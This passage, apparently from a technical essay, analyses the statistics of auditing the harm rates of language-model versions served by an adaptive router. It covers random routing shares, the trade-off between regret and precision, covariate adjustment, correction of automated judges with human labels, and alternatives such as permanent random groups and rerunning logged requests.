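If A handled everything, there would be 200,000 dissatisfied users and 2,000 harmful replies. Under the t^−0.24 schedule, dissatisfaction rises by 0.7% and harm by almost 10%. A provider that tracks only user satisfaction would hardly notice the audit's effect, even though the audit makes the system meaningfully less safe.

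The added harm is also spread unevenly. About 105 of the 190 added harmful replies are to sensitive requests. Early users also face more risk, because a random share of t^−0.24 routes about 250 of the first 1,000 requests at random but only 36 of the last 1,000.

The total number of satisfied users lost to the random share keeps growing, even though the added loss per request shrinks towards zero, as Liang and Bojinov point out. They conclude that the mixed design and the bandit eventually make the same decisions, which is true of the average request. A good bandit that ignores the content of requests would lose about 80 satisfied users in a million while learning that A is better, and about 90 in ten million. The random share under t^−0.24 adds 1,430 in the first case and about 8,200 in the second. For a large service, the audit could easily lose more satisfied users than the router's own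 learning does.

The formula compares the two designs at a single request, given the same history. If the router also learns from forced requests, it may detect B's improvement sooner, which would make the true loss to users smaller.

### When random routing reduces harm

The second measure can be positive or negative, depending on what the router has learned to favour. Suppose the satisfaction rates were swapped, to 80% for B and 74% for A, while the harm rates stayed the same. The router would always pick B, and the service would produce 10,000 harmful replies in a million requests. Under t^−0.24, random routing would still add 1,430 dissatisfied users but would prevent about 190 harmful replies.

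A router that bases its choices on the content of requests can produce the same reversal less visibly. If it sends ordinary requests to A and sensitive ones to B, the service's harm rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 0.64%, slightly worse than the 0.6% under purely random routing. The service still looks safe because A handles nine-tenths of the traffic.

This is a poor reason to choose a large random share. When the router always picks B, moving all traffic to A would prevent 8,000 harmful replies, about 40 times as many as the random share does. The reversal means a provider can't assume that random routing makes users less safe whenever it makes them less satisfied, or that a router that pleases users also protects them.

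### Why more precision always costs more

With a constant share, the standard error of B's harm rate is about √(r/N_B), where r is the rate and N_B is the number of forced requests that B receives. The user cost is N_B · Δ, where Δ is the gap between the versions in whichever measure the provider uses. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the cost gives

√(r/N_B) · √(N_B · Δ) = √(r · Δ).

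N_B cancels, so no choice of share makes the estimate more precise without increasing the harm to users. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forced requests, which also quadruples the harm. In the running example, narrowing the interval for B from ±0.12 to ±0.06 percentage points means raising a constant share from 5% to 20%. This increases the number of added dissatisfied users from 1,500 to 6,000 and added harmful replies from 200 to 800.

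*Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* (Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) shows that this limit holds for any algorithm and any method of analysis. In the worst case, the estimation error times the square root of the regret can't fall below a constant. The proof, in the paper's online appendix, compares two situations that differ only in the average result of the worse option, by a small amount 2ϕ. Only trials of the worse option can distinguish the two situations, and on the order of 1/ϕ² such trials are needed. Each one adds the gap between the options to the regret, so a design with little regret has few of these trials and can't detect small differences.

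*Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* calls a design Pareto optimal if no other design reduces error or regret without increasing the other. Its algorithm first finds the best option, then keeps trying the rejected ones with a probability that shrinks as t^−α. After n trials, regret is about n^(1−α) and error about n^(−(1−α)/2), so error times the square root of regret stays roughly constant for any α from 0 to 1. In 1,000 simulated runs with two options, a larger α meant less regret. The estimates still averaged close to the truth but varied more from run to run. The journal version extends the approach to experiments that can update only a few times, such as clinical trials.

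A provider can't use the frontier to choose α, because every value of α is on it. The frontier also ignores constant factors, so shares of 1% and 20% count as equivalent. However, *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) does identify a point beyond which cutting the share stops being worthwhile. When options may be nearly equal, the bandit's own regret can be of order √n, so shrinking the random share faster than t^(−1/2) worsens the estimates without noticeably reducing total regret. Similarly, in the running example, a share of t^(−1/2) loses about 60 satisfied users in a million, already fewer than the roughly 80 that the router loses by itself.

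Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, argue that a worst-case frontier is often too pessimistic. They study experiments in which the better option varies from person to person, and show that in most cases a design can beat the worst-case frontier on both error and regret. One reason may be that, by the formula for users' loss, users lose nothing from random routing on requests where the versions are equally good. *The Explore-Exploit Tradeoff Redefined* builds on a related method, inverse gap weighting, which gives an option a lower probability the further its predicted reward is below the best. But an auditor can't rely only on requests where users lose little, because the versions may differ most in harm on the others.

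### An optimum that depends on how the provider counts users

To pick one point on the frontier, a provider has to decide how much precision is worth. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, do this with a combined objective,

λ · (sum of the estimation errors for all options) + (1 − λ) · (average regret per trial),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and each error is a root mean squared error. Suppose a worse option receives a fraction p of N trials, its results have standard deviation σ, and it falls short of the best option by Δ. Its contribution is approximately

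λσ/√(Np) + (1 − λ)pΔ.

The first term falls as p grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest at

p = [λσ / (2(1 − λ)Δ√N)]^(2/3).

This fraction shrinks as N^(−1/3), so the number of trials, Np, grows as N^(2/3). With ten times the traffic, each worse option should get about 4.6 times as many requests.

In the running example, σ is about 0.1 for B's harm marks. With λ = 0.5 and the cost measured in satisfaction, B's best allocation is about 8,800 requests in a million, close to what t^(−1/3) provides. If the provider measures the cost in harmful replies instead, the gap is smaller and the best allocation rises to about 33,800. Setting the weight λ to 0.5 treats a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the standard error as worth 1,000 dissatisfied users per million, and people outside the statistics team can debate the choice in those terms.

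The N^(2/3) rate depends on a value judgement. Lin and colleagues divide regret by N, so one user's bad experience counts for less in a larger service. If they used total regret instead, the best number of trials for B would not depend on N. They note that an earlier method, ForcingBalance, multiplies the error by √N, which makes the best allocation a fixed fraction of the traffic. Dividing regret by N makes sense if a larger service also has more to gain from accurate results, because its decisions affect more people. For serious harms, a provider might reasonably prefer a fixed limit on the number of people exposed.

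Lin and colleagues propose three policies that reach the optimal rate without knowing the true gaps and variances in advance.

- The Static-Allocation Rate Policy (SARP) explores with probability c·t^(−1/3), using a fixed distribution such as a uniform draw, and otherwise follows any good bandit algorithm. The experimenter chooses the constant c.
- The Neyman-Adaptive Rate Policy (NARP) has the same structure, but estimates the constant from the data and explores options with more variable results more often.
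- The Plug-in Oracle Rate Policy (PORP) estimates every gap and variance, solves for the best allocation numerically at nearly every step, and draws from the result.

They compared the policies in 1,000 simulated experiments with eight options, 1,000 trials and λ = 0.5. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Policy | Combined objective | Average regret | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed allocation, with gaps and variances known | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.99 |
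| ForcingBalance | 1.42 | 0.78 | 2.06 |
| PORP | 1.45 | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| NARP | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.75 |
| Uniform | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| SARP | 1.78 | 0.45 | 3.10 |

SARP did no better overall than uniform sampling here, because its regret was low but its errors were much larger. It did better than NARP in a six-option test where one option was clearly best, and noticeably worse in a ten-option test where the leading options were close. Lin and colleagues also resampled performance ratings from a field experiment with 1,330 interns, this time with λ = 0.1. PORP performed best, and SARP beat NARP at the larger sample sizes. SARP took 75 microseconds per decision and PORP took 277, a difference that hardly matters when a language model takes seconds to reply.

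SARP has an advantage for harm audits that these scores don't measure. With a uniform draw, it is the Mixture Adaptive Design with δ_t = c·t^(−1/3), apart from one fixed trial of each option at the start. PORP and NARP impose a quota that guarantees the next trial to any option with fewer than roughly √t trials. Every other option then has a routing probability of zero, so the proof that inverse-probability weighting is unbiased no longer holds. An auditor would have to replace the quota with a random draw. If NARP used harm marks to set its exploration, it would also stop exploring any version with no recorded harm, except to fill the quota, because that version's estimated variance would be zero.

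### Using t^(−1/3) in a monitored audit

Liang and Bojinov's published proof requires the random share to shrink more slowly than t^(−1/4), so it doesn't cover the t^(−1/3) schedule, although the looser argument given earlier does. The estimate is still unbiased, so an auditor who looks once at the end can use t^(−1/3) with an ordinary large-sample interval. An auditor who monitors continuously and wants to stay within the published theorem could use t^(−0.24), which would result in about 980 more dissatisfied users and 130 more harmful replies over a million requests.

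The provider can satisfy the theorem with less burden on users by using t^(−1/3) but committing to never let the share fall below 1%. The schedule reaches 1% at exactly the millionth request, so the first million requests are routed just as before. The theorem now applies, however, because its condition concerns only the long run. Since a promise about later traffic can change whether the theorem covers the same data, the condition guarantees little at any particular sample size. The auditor should focus more on the number of harmful replies behind the estimate, which is about 75 for B under this schedule.

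### The recommended schedules

Liang and Bojinov recommend four kinds of schedule. They suggest t^−0.24 for managers who mainly want low regret, and a constant share for those who want an answer as soon as possible. The other two combine these.

One schedule lets the share shrink until a planned end date and then holds it constant. A manager might hope for a clear result within two weeks and, failing that, keep collecting data at a steady rate. If the share is t^−0.24 and the planned end is the millionth request, the share stays at 3.6% from then on. The difference is small at first, with about 36,300 forced requests over the next million, compared with 33,100 if the share kept shrinking.

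The remaining schedule keeps the share constant at first and then shrinks it. Liang and Bojinov recommend it when effects are small, since a bandit can't learn much from the first few results. It also suits a harm audit. If the provider caps t^−0.24 at 5%, the share stays at 5% until about request 264,000 and then declines as before. Over a million requests, this results in about 125 fewer dissatisfied users and 17 fewer harmful replies than uncapped t^−0.24, while the interval for B's harm rate becomes only about 2% wider. The early requests that the cap removes from the random share have low weights and would add relatively little precision to the final estimate.

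If the audit's end date is known, a constant share is slightly more efficient still. But a shrinking share gives the auditor more data early on, when finding a badly behaved version is most urgent, and it reduces the loss to users per request in an audit that may run for years.

### Randomising less or stopping sooner

A fifty-fifty test exposes more users to the worse option per request, but it can also finish earlier. Liang and Bojinov also compared how well off each design left users in their stopping test, where the mixed design's median delay was zero steps with a large difference and 275 with a small one. Once the fifty-fifty test reached a conclusion, it sent everyone to the winning option until the mixed design reached one too. The mixed design earned more reward in both settings, although the two were practically equal in the longest runs with the small difference.

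The advantage can nearly disappear in a harm audit. In the running example, the confidence sequence for the difference typically excludes zero once its half-width falls below 0.8 points. This takes roughly 3,500 requests in a fifty-fifty test and 27,000 under t^−0.24, if the auditor tunes each interval for that sample size. B answers about 1,700 requests in the first case and 1,600 in the second. Both tests therefore lead to around 100 extra dissatisfied users and 13 extra harmful replies, but the fifty-fifty test needs only about an eighth as many requests.

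The mixed design does better in the published simulations because the option it rarely uses also has fewer successes, so few observations get large weights. But in the harm audit, the rarely used version produces most of the harmful replies, and these replies inflate the variance.

A short fifty-fifty test is therefore a serious alternative when the auditor only wants to know which version is more harmful. But its result covers only a few thousand requests, which might all arrive within minutes. The random share is more useful for measuring a rate over a long period or finding out whether it has changed.

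### Whether users may be sent to a version believed worse

The users whom the random share sends to B get worse service on average, and most of them will never know. Medical researchers face a similar problem, and a common standard in their field is equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Equipoise still holds on the question the audit is meant to answer if nobody yet knows which version is more harmful. The router's data are already enough to conclude that B satisfies fewer people, but they don't directly measure harm. The known disadvantage for users sent to B is a moderately less satisfying reply.

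The argument for random routing weakens as evidence accumulates. Once the interval shows that B is more harmful, further random routing exposes people to a known risk to make the estimate more precise. That precision can still be useful, for instance if a regulator needs the rate, but the users exposed to the risk have not agreed to it.

The benefit to other users can be large. An audit that forces N_B requests to B does as much harm as letting B handle N_B ordinary ones. Under t^−0.24, N_B is 23,900. If the finding keeps B from taking over during an outage that affects 100,000 requests, it prevents about 800 harmful replies, while the audit causes about 190. This calculation assumes that the provider will act on the result, and the audit is hard to justify if nobody intends to.

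Consent is the harder problem. Companies often run experiments without asking participants separately. Lin and colleagues mention that the organisation behind the internship experiment ran it as part of its normal programme, with no separate consent process for research. Li and colleagues describe how customers accused Amazon of price discrimination after discovering that it had randomly varied DVD prices in 2000 to measure demand. A provider can reduce the risk of a similar reaction by stating publicly that it routes a small share of requests at random, and why.

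Sensitive requests need separate treatment, because a harmful reply about self-harm or medication can do damage that later improvements can't undo. Exempting these requests from random routing would remove more than half of the added harm in the running example, but it would also leave the auditor with no estimate of B's harm rate where that rate is highest. A smaller random share for these requests keeps the estimate unbiased but widens the interval. If reviewers can judge harm from the text alone, the provider could generate B's reply without showing it to the user.

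Random routing seems defensible if the provider already considers the version fit to serve users, limits users' total losses in advance, and stops randomizing once the uncertainty is gone. It seems much harder to defend for a version the provider would not otherwise let anyone use.

### A procedure for setting the share

A provider can settle the design in five steps, shown here for an audit of a million requests with continuous monitoring.

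1. Choose a target precision that matches the decision. Suppose the auditor wants to know the difference in harm rates to within 0.3 percentage points. With an expected rate of 1% for B and a multiplier of 3.04 standard errors, B needs 0.01 × 3.04² / 0.003² ≈ 10,300 replies. With two versions, this takes 20,500 forced requests, or a share of about 2.1%.
2. Set a cost limit and compare. This share would add about 620 dissatisfied users and 82 harmful replies, which fits within a limit of, say, 100 harmful replies. The estimate depends on B's harm rate, which is what the audit is supposed to find out, so the provider should also try a pessimistic value. If B's rate were 2%, the audit would add 185 harmful replies and break the limit. The provider could then accept a wider interval or, if the limit applies per million requests, spread the audit over more traffic.
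3. Choose the schedule. A constant 2.1% is the most efficient choice for an audit with a known end. For one that continues indefinitely, the share can start there and shrink later.
4. Set a lower limit for as long as the audit runs, based on the change that the auditor wants to notice. With a minimum share of 1%, B receives at least 500 of every 100,000 requests. About 5 of its replies would be harmful at a rate of 1%, and about 15 if the rate tripled, which is enough to raise the alarm.
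5. Write down a rule for withdrawing a version. The simplest is to withdraw B when the confidence sequence for the difference lies entirely above zero.

The withdrawal rule does more than any other step to limit harm. In the running example, it would typically remove B after about 1,800 replies, limiting the harmful replies added by the audit to about 15 instead of 82. A worse version does more harm per reply, but the audit also catches it sooner. If 2% of B's replies were harmful, the rule would typically act after fewer than 800 replies, and the audit would add about 14 harmful replies instead of 185.

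Early withdrawal leaves the auditor with an estimate that is accurate only to within about 0.8 points. It also tends to make the estimate too high, so the auditor should report the whole interval. A provider that needs more precision could wait until the interval lies entirely above 0.5 points. For the most serious harms, it might instead suspend a version after a single confirmed case.

Withdrawing B has to include removing it as a backup, or it could still take over all the traffic during an outage. The rule should also apply to A, because a router that learns from user satisfaction may be sending most users to the more harmful version.

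## Getting more precision from the same random share

Random routing is somewhat worse for users, so an auditor should learn as much as possible from each reply it produces. Several methods can narrow the interval without randomly routing more users. Some halve its width in published tests but barely narrow it when only 1% of replies are harmful.

### Predicting harm from the request

Plain IPW does not use the content of a request, even though a question about medication is more likely to get a harmful reply than one about cooking. Covariate adjustment uses this information in three steps.

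1. Before the draw, a model predicts the probability m̂ that B's reply to this request would be harmful.
2. If B handles the request, the auditor divides the prediction error, Y − m̂, by B's routing probability.
3. The auditor adds the result to the prediction.

Request i therefore contributes m̂_i + Z_i(B) · (Y_i − m̂_i)/p_i(B), and the estimate is the average over all N requests. Suppose the millionth request in the running example is sensitive. The predicted risk is 5.5%, and B's routing probability is 1.8%.

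| | Term if A answers | Term if B answers | Expected term |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's reply would be harmless | 0.055 | −3.0 | 0 |
| B's reply would be harmful | 0.055 | 52.1 | 1 |

The expected term equals the true outcome in both rows, whatever the prediction, because the expected correction is Y − m̂. A bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If the model predicted 50% for every request, the interval would be about five times as wide as with plain IPW.

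This argument requires that the prediction not depend on the draw. If the provider fits the model on the whole log and the model memorises every reply B gave, all the prediction errors are zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the model's average prediction. Li and Zhao prove that predictions built only from earlier data keep the estimate exactly unbiased, even when traffic drifts.

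Confidence intervals can be too narrow even when the estimates are centred on the truth. Li and Zhao simulated 1,000 runs of an experiment that assigned 2,000 people by coin flip. When they fitted a random forest, a flexible prediction method, on all the data, the estimates were centred on the truth but the 95% intervals contained it only 68.7% of the time, because the forest's errors on data it had already seen were misleadingly small. With forests fitted only on earlier participants, coverage was 96.5%. A provider can follow the same rule by refitting its prediction model each night and using it the next day.

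### MADCovar and its published gains

Molitor and Gold add covariate adjustment to the Mixture Adaptive Design and call the result MADCovar. Its confidence sequence uses Liang and Bojinov's width formula, with squared prediction errors in place of squared outcomes. The asymptotic guarantee still holds if the predictions stay bounded.

Molitor and Gold ran 100 simulations of 10,000 units each, with Thompson sampling, a random share of t^(−1/5) and linear regression for the predictions. Three covariates affected the outcome, and 2 to 47 others did not. They report precision gains of 40–70% when the three relevant covariates had a medium or strong effect. With many covariates and at most 1,000 units, MADCovar could do worse than the original design because the regression fitted noise. For such cases, they suggest regularised regression, which limits the size of the fitted coefficients.

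The reported gains are larger than the published equations for the simulation seem to imply. If Thompson sampling soon favours the better treatment, the width formula gives a sequence about 38% narrower with strong covariates and 18% narrower with medium ones. The reported figures may measure precision in some other way.

Molitor and Gold also resampled data from a trial that tested ways to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans on about 32,000 participants. They used 13 of the trial's roughly 25 interventions and found gains of up to 60–75%. Participants rated their hostility from 1 to 100 before and after the intervention, and the earlier rating probably predicts the later one well.

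Part of this gain may not come from covariates. Plain IPW multiplies the whole outcome by a large weight, so its estimate is noisy when the average outcome is high, even if outcomes hardly vary between people. For ratings with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, predicting 60 for everyone would narrow the interval by about 60%. A harm audit can't gain much this way, because the average outcome is close to zero.

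### How much to expect for rare harms

For harm marks, the fraction of variance removed equals the average predicted risk among the requests on which B would do harm, provided that the predicted risks are accurate and B's routing probability is low and roughly constant.

In the running example, 45% of B's harmful replies are to ordinary requests, which have a 0.5% risk of harm, and 55% are to sensitive requests, which have a 5.5% risk. The average risk across these harmful replies is 3.25%, so a model that perfectly separates the two types of request narrows the interval by only 1.6%. For a harm 100 times rarer, with the same elevenfold difference in risk, the variance would fall by about 0.03%.

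A useful gain in precision requires a model that can predict individual failures. Suppose it identified a group containing 1% of requests, and B's replies to half of them were harmful. That group would account for half of B's harmful replies, and the interval would be about 14% narrower. But a provider that could predict harm this well should probably stop sending those requests to B.

### Moving traffic to versions with too little data

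MADMod, also by Molitor and Gold, changes the routing. Each version starts with an importance weight of 1. The weight begins to shrink once the confidence sequence for the difference between that version and a reference version excludes zero. The system multiplies the bandit algorithm's probabilities by these weights, then redistributes the probability this removes in proportion to the weights.

Suppose the algorithm gives three versions probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, and the first version's weight has fallen to 0.5. Its probability drops to 45%, which leaves 45% to share out. The system divides this in proportion to the weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, adding 9%, 18% and 18%, so the final probabilities are 54%, 24% and 22%. The system sets these probabilities before the draw, so IPW remains unbiased.

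Molitor and Gold tested MADMod in 100 paired simulations of up to 20,000 units each. The control had a 50% success rate, and the four treatments had rates of 60%, 62%, 80% and 82%. MADMod missed fewer real effects than the original design, especially for the two weaker treatments, but it assigned significantly more units to those two treatments. Unlike Simchi-Levi and Wang's Pareto-optimal algorithm, MADMod has not been proven optimal, but it can be added to almost any bandit algorithm.

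When there are many versions, targeting one can lead to far fewer dissatisfied users and harmful replies than increasing the uniform share. Suppose a service has version A and nine others that all behave like B, and the auditor wants 10,000 more replies from one of the nine. A uniform draw would need 100,000 more forced requests, adding 5,400 dissatisfied users and 720 harmful replies. Moving 10,000 requests directly from A would add only 600 dissatisfied users and 80 harmful replies.

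A drawback of MADMod's rule for harm audits is that a version exactly as safe as the reference will usually never reach significance, so its weight would stay at 1 and it would keep receiving extra traffic. The auditor could also lower the weight once the interval is narrow enough. NARP, by contrast, explores more where results vary more, whether or not the auditor has reached a conclusion.

### Giving less weight to periods with little data

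Adaptive weighting changes only the analysis, by giving less weight to periods when B had a low routing probability. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give each term a second weight h_t, and divide the weighted sum by the sum of the h_t. If B's harm rate is a stable r, the variance is roughly

r · Σ(h_t²/p_t) / (Σh_t)².

Setting h_t = p_t turns this into r/Σp_t, which is r/N_B. The weights therefore remove the factor 1/(1 − a²) that arises with plain IPW when the share shrinks as t^−a. But when harm drifts, the weights shift the estimate towards periods when B had more traffic. The table's last column shows the effect in the earlier drift example, where the true average is 1.0%.

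| Weight h_t | Variance relative to r/N_B, share t^−0.24 | Variance relative to r/N_B, share t^(−1/3) | Expected estimate under drift, share t^−0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00% |
| √p_t | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.96% |
| p_t | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91% |

With these schedules, the best weights narrow the interval by only 3% and 6%. They help more when the router greatly changes how much traffic it sends to B. If B's probability is 1.8% in the first half and 0.2% in the second, weighting by p_t narrows the interval by 40% when harm is stable. But under the same drift in harm, it gives an estimate of 0.6%, the same as the misleading raw rate. The method narrows the interval most when traffic to B varies a lot, which is also when drift distorts the estimate most.

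In the drift simulation by Li and Zhao, the outcomes of two options rose steadily over 200 units and averaged 100.5 and 201. Adaptive weighting underestimated the first average by 9.0 and overestimated the second by 8.0, so it overstated the difference by 17%. Plain IPW was off by about 0.5 and 0.3, which is consistent with simulation noise.

Hadad and colleagues assume stable outcomes and mainly want a normally distributed estimate. Their proof doesn't cover h_t = p_t, because those weights depend on future routing probabilities. Instead, they use √p_t or a rule based on a guess about how the probabilities will change. In their longest simulations, with 100,000 observations, the worst option sometimes received only about 50, yet the intervals had roughly correct coverage. This offers little reassurance for a harm audit, because 50 replies at a 1% harm rate would include no harmful ones about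 60% of the time. The intervals are also valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

Plain IPW is the safer main estimate for an audit of average harm over a period. The weighted estimate can serve as a check, since a clear gap between the two suggests that B's harm rate has changed.

### Routing and review as separate draws

So far, the auditor has judged every reply from B. Suppose instead that human reviewers see only some of them. A request goes to version B with probability p, and B's reply then goes to a reviewer with probability q, so each reviewed reply has weight 1/(p · q).

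With a constant 5% random share and a router that always picks A, B answers 25,000 of a million requests, and 250 of those replies are harmful. Each of B's replies has a routing weight of 40. If reviewers see a random tenth of B's replies, each reviewed reply counts 400 times, and the half-width of the interval grows from 0.12 to 0.39 percentage points.

With random review, a provider could cut the random share to 0.5%, review all 2,500 of B's replies, and get the same precision. The random share would then leave 150 users dissatisfied instead of 1,500 and produce 20 harmful replies instead of 200. Routing more requests to B than people can review makes sense only if the unreviewed replies are also useful, for instance because an automated judge can mark them.

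### Correcting an automated judge

An automated judge, usually another language model, can mark all 25,000 replies cheaply. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 200 harmful replies and about 248 harmless ones, giving an apparent harm rate of 1.8%, almost twice the true rate of 1%.

Prediction-powered inference corrects this with a random sample of human labels. The auditor compares the judge's marks with the human labels in the sample, then subtracts the judge's average error from the harm rate calculated from its marks on the other replies. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to ranking systems and tests it on a public benchmark and in a production A/B test.

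Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared this correction with two others in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Their variance formulas give the following half-widths for the example, with 2,500 human labels and judge marks on the other 22,500 replies.

| Method | Half-width, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.39 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.46 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.32 |
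| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.57 |

The simple correction does worse than ignoring the judge. The judge makes about 298 errors, compared with 250 actual harms, so its error rate is harder to measure than the harm rate. Even with unlimited judge marks, the simple correction helps only if errors are rarer than harms or at most slightly more common. Few judges would be that accurate for a harm that occurs in one reply in 10,000.

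The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's marks by a factor λ. The best value here is about 0.40, close to the 45% of flagged replies that are harmful. With that value, the interval is as narrow as about 3,700 human labels alone would give. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, no standard method is more precise in large samples. To keep the estimate exactly unbiased, the auditor has to choose λ without using the labels in the sample, for instance from earlier audits.

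The Rogan–Gladen correction, the formula from the earlier discussion of rare harms, uses the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate. It gives the widest interval here, but an auditor might be able to reuse last month's labels if neither rate has changed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, under this assumption, an estimator of this kind can stay unbiased even when the human-labelled sample differs from the replies being audited.

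The auditor should check the judge separately on each version. A judge that favours a cautious tone, for instance, could make one version look safer than it is. Ao and colleagues prove that if a judge's bias can differ between versions, no number of judge scores is enough to identify the best version reliably. In one of their simulations with such a bias, a method that used only the judge never picked the best version.

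### Choosing which replies people review

Human labels are more informative when reviewers concentrate on replies where the judge is likely to be wrong. In the example, 55% of flagged replies are false alarms, while only 0.2% of unflagged replies are harmful. With 2,500 labels, reviewers can check all 448 flagged replies and a random 8.4% of the rest.

A plain average of these labels would give a harm rate of about 8%, eight times the true rate. Weighting each label by 1/q corrects this. The 200 flagged harms count once each, and the roughly four harms found among the unflagged replies count 12 times each, for an expected total of 250. The confidence interval's half-width is about 0.22 percentage points, and getting the same precision from randomly chosen replies would take about 7,800 labels. However, a fifth of the estimate depends on about four replies, so the interval is only approximate.

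Ao and colleagues prove that the best review probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. By this rule, a flagged reply in the example should be about 16 times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one. Their algorithm learns these probabilities during the audit. In one synthetic test, where a human review cost 20 times as much as a judge score, the algorithm cost about 10% less than a fixed review rate and identified the best version equally often.

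The saving varied with the setting. In other synthetic tests, adaptive review cut costs by 48–50%. When half the cases had much noisier judge errors than the other half, it saved 7.8%, or 21.2% if the algorithm was given the size of the errors from the start. The 90% reduction in the paper's abstract comes from a test on customer support tickets that used a fixed 10% review rate, so it measures the saving over having people review everything.

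The weights in Ao and colleagues' method cover only the review step, because each version in their setting gets randomly drawn cases. With a learning router, the auditor also has to correct for routing. The corrections can be nested so that request i contributes

m̂_i + (Z_i/p_i) · [ĝ_i − m̂_i + (R_i/q_i) · (Y_i − ĝ_i)],

where ĝ_i is the judge's mark for B's reply and R_i is 1 if a person reviewed it. On average over the review draw, the bracket equals Y_i − m̂_i. Averaging over the routing draw then gives Y_i, as before.

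The provider has to log q_i when it requests the review, and keep it above zero for every kind of reply, including those the judge rates as harmless. Human labels often arrive late, so Ao and colleagues widen the confidence sequence according to the number of reviews still pending. In their tests with three patterns of delay, the median audit needed at most three extra steps.

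## Audits that use a fixed random group, chosen test prompts or no randomisation

With a shrinking random share, the provider has to log a probability for every request and still sends some users to a worse version. Other audits avoid one or both of these burdens, but they either need a stronger assumption or measure something different. The table applies them to the running example of a million requests, with a router that almost always picks A.

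| Method | Added dissatisfied users | Added harmful replies | Half-width for B's harm rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking share, t^−0.24 | 1,430 | 190 | 0.13 |
| Permanent random group, 5% of traffic | 1,500 | 200 | 0.12 |
| 25,000 logged requests rerun on B | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Prompts chosen by the auditor | 0 | 0 | No estimate of the average |
| The router's own traffic, nothing forced | 0 | 0 | About 0.8, if harm is stable and requests are comparable |

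### A permanent random group

In a permanent random group, a fixed fraction of users or requests always gets a randomly drawn version, and the router handles the rest. Each version's probability of being drawn is constant throughout the group, so a plain average of harm across B's replies in the group estimates B's harm rate on all traffic, even if that rate changes over time.

Yahoo ran a fixed random group on its front page in 2009. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes how the company used browser cookies to sort visitors into groups. One group saw a featured news article drawn at random from about 20 and produced about 40 million records in ten days. In another group, an algorithm showed the article with the highest estimated click rate and updated its estimates every five minutes.

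The team used the random records to estimate how a different selection rule would have performed. They went through the records in order and kept only those where the rule would have picked the same article as the random draw, which is about one record in 20 when there are 20 articles. The estimates were very close to the live group's click rates, both for individual articles and for each day overall. An auditor could use the same procedure to predict a new router's harm rate before launch, and would keep half the records if there were only two versions.

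Business rules sometimes overrode the live system's algorithm and forced an article onto the page, and the log did not record when this happened. Li and colleagues found that these rules changed the click rates of different algorithms by roughly the same factor on any given day, so comparisons between algorithms remained valid even though the absolute rates were inaccurate.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, inserted random videos into ordinary feeds for about two weeks in 2022, without telling users. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,186,059 insertions, each drawn uniformly from 7,583 videos. These made up about 0.4% of what the users in the dataset saw over a month. The company kept the insertion probability secret for commercial reasons. An outsider can still average the results, because every video had the same chance of being inserted, but can't check whether the number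 of insertions matches that probability.

The published data also show how later filtering can bias a random sample. The experiment began with more than 200,000 users, but the researchers kept only the 27,285 who had seen at least ten random videos. In a harm audit, the same filter could remove people who left because of a harmful reply, which would make B look safer than it is.

The IRS, the US tax authority, is more like a harm auditor, because it wants both to catch underpayment and to know how common it is. It examines about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, alongside targeted audits meant to recover money. It uses only the random audits to estimate underreported individual income tax. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one system could do both. They used the random audits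 from 2006 to 2014 as a test population, from which each method chose 600 returns a year. Bias and standard deviation in the table are percentages of the true average underpayment.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| All audits targeted, average predicted by a model | $43.6 million | 16.4 | 8.8 |
| Targeted audits plus a separate random group | $41.3 million | 4.3 | 37.4 |
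| Known probability for every return, inverse weights | $40.5 million | 0.6 | 24.5 |

The separate random group is unbiased in theory, and Henderson and colleagues attribute its measured bias to the very small sample. The last method audits risky returns more often but gives every return a known chance of being audited, much like the Mixture Adaptive Design. It recovered almost as much money as the separate group. Its estimate had a standard deviation about a third lower because it also used the targeted audits.

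The same gain is available in a harm audit if the router sometimes chooses B. Suppose 10% of requests are forced, and the router sends ordinary requests to B and sensitive ones to A. The half-width for B is then 0.085 percentage points using only the forced requests, and 0.063 using all of B's replies with inverse-probability weights. If the router always picks A, including all of B's replies brings no gain, because they all come from forced requests.

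A permanent group also puts most of the burden on a few users. If 100,000 people send ten requests each and 5% of them are in the group, each member gets about five replies from B and everyone else gets almost none. But the provider can keep each member on one version for months and measure harm that builds up over time. Keeping members on one version makes the estimate less precise, because one person's requests tend to be alike. With ten requests per user and a correlation of 0.1 between the harm marks on the same user's requests, the interval is 38% wider.

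### Rerunning logged requests

For language models, the strongest alternative to random routing is rerunning requests. A provider can find out how B would have answered a request by sending it to B afterwards, without showing anyone the reply. A reviewer can often judge a reply from the text alone, so rerunning a request on both versions reveals both potential outcomes. The router's choices then no longer matter, and no user gets a worse reply. Yahoo could not do this because it measured clicks, which require a visitor.

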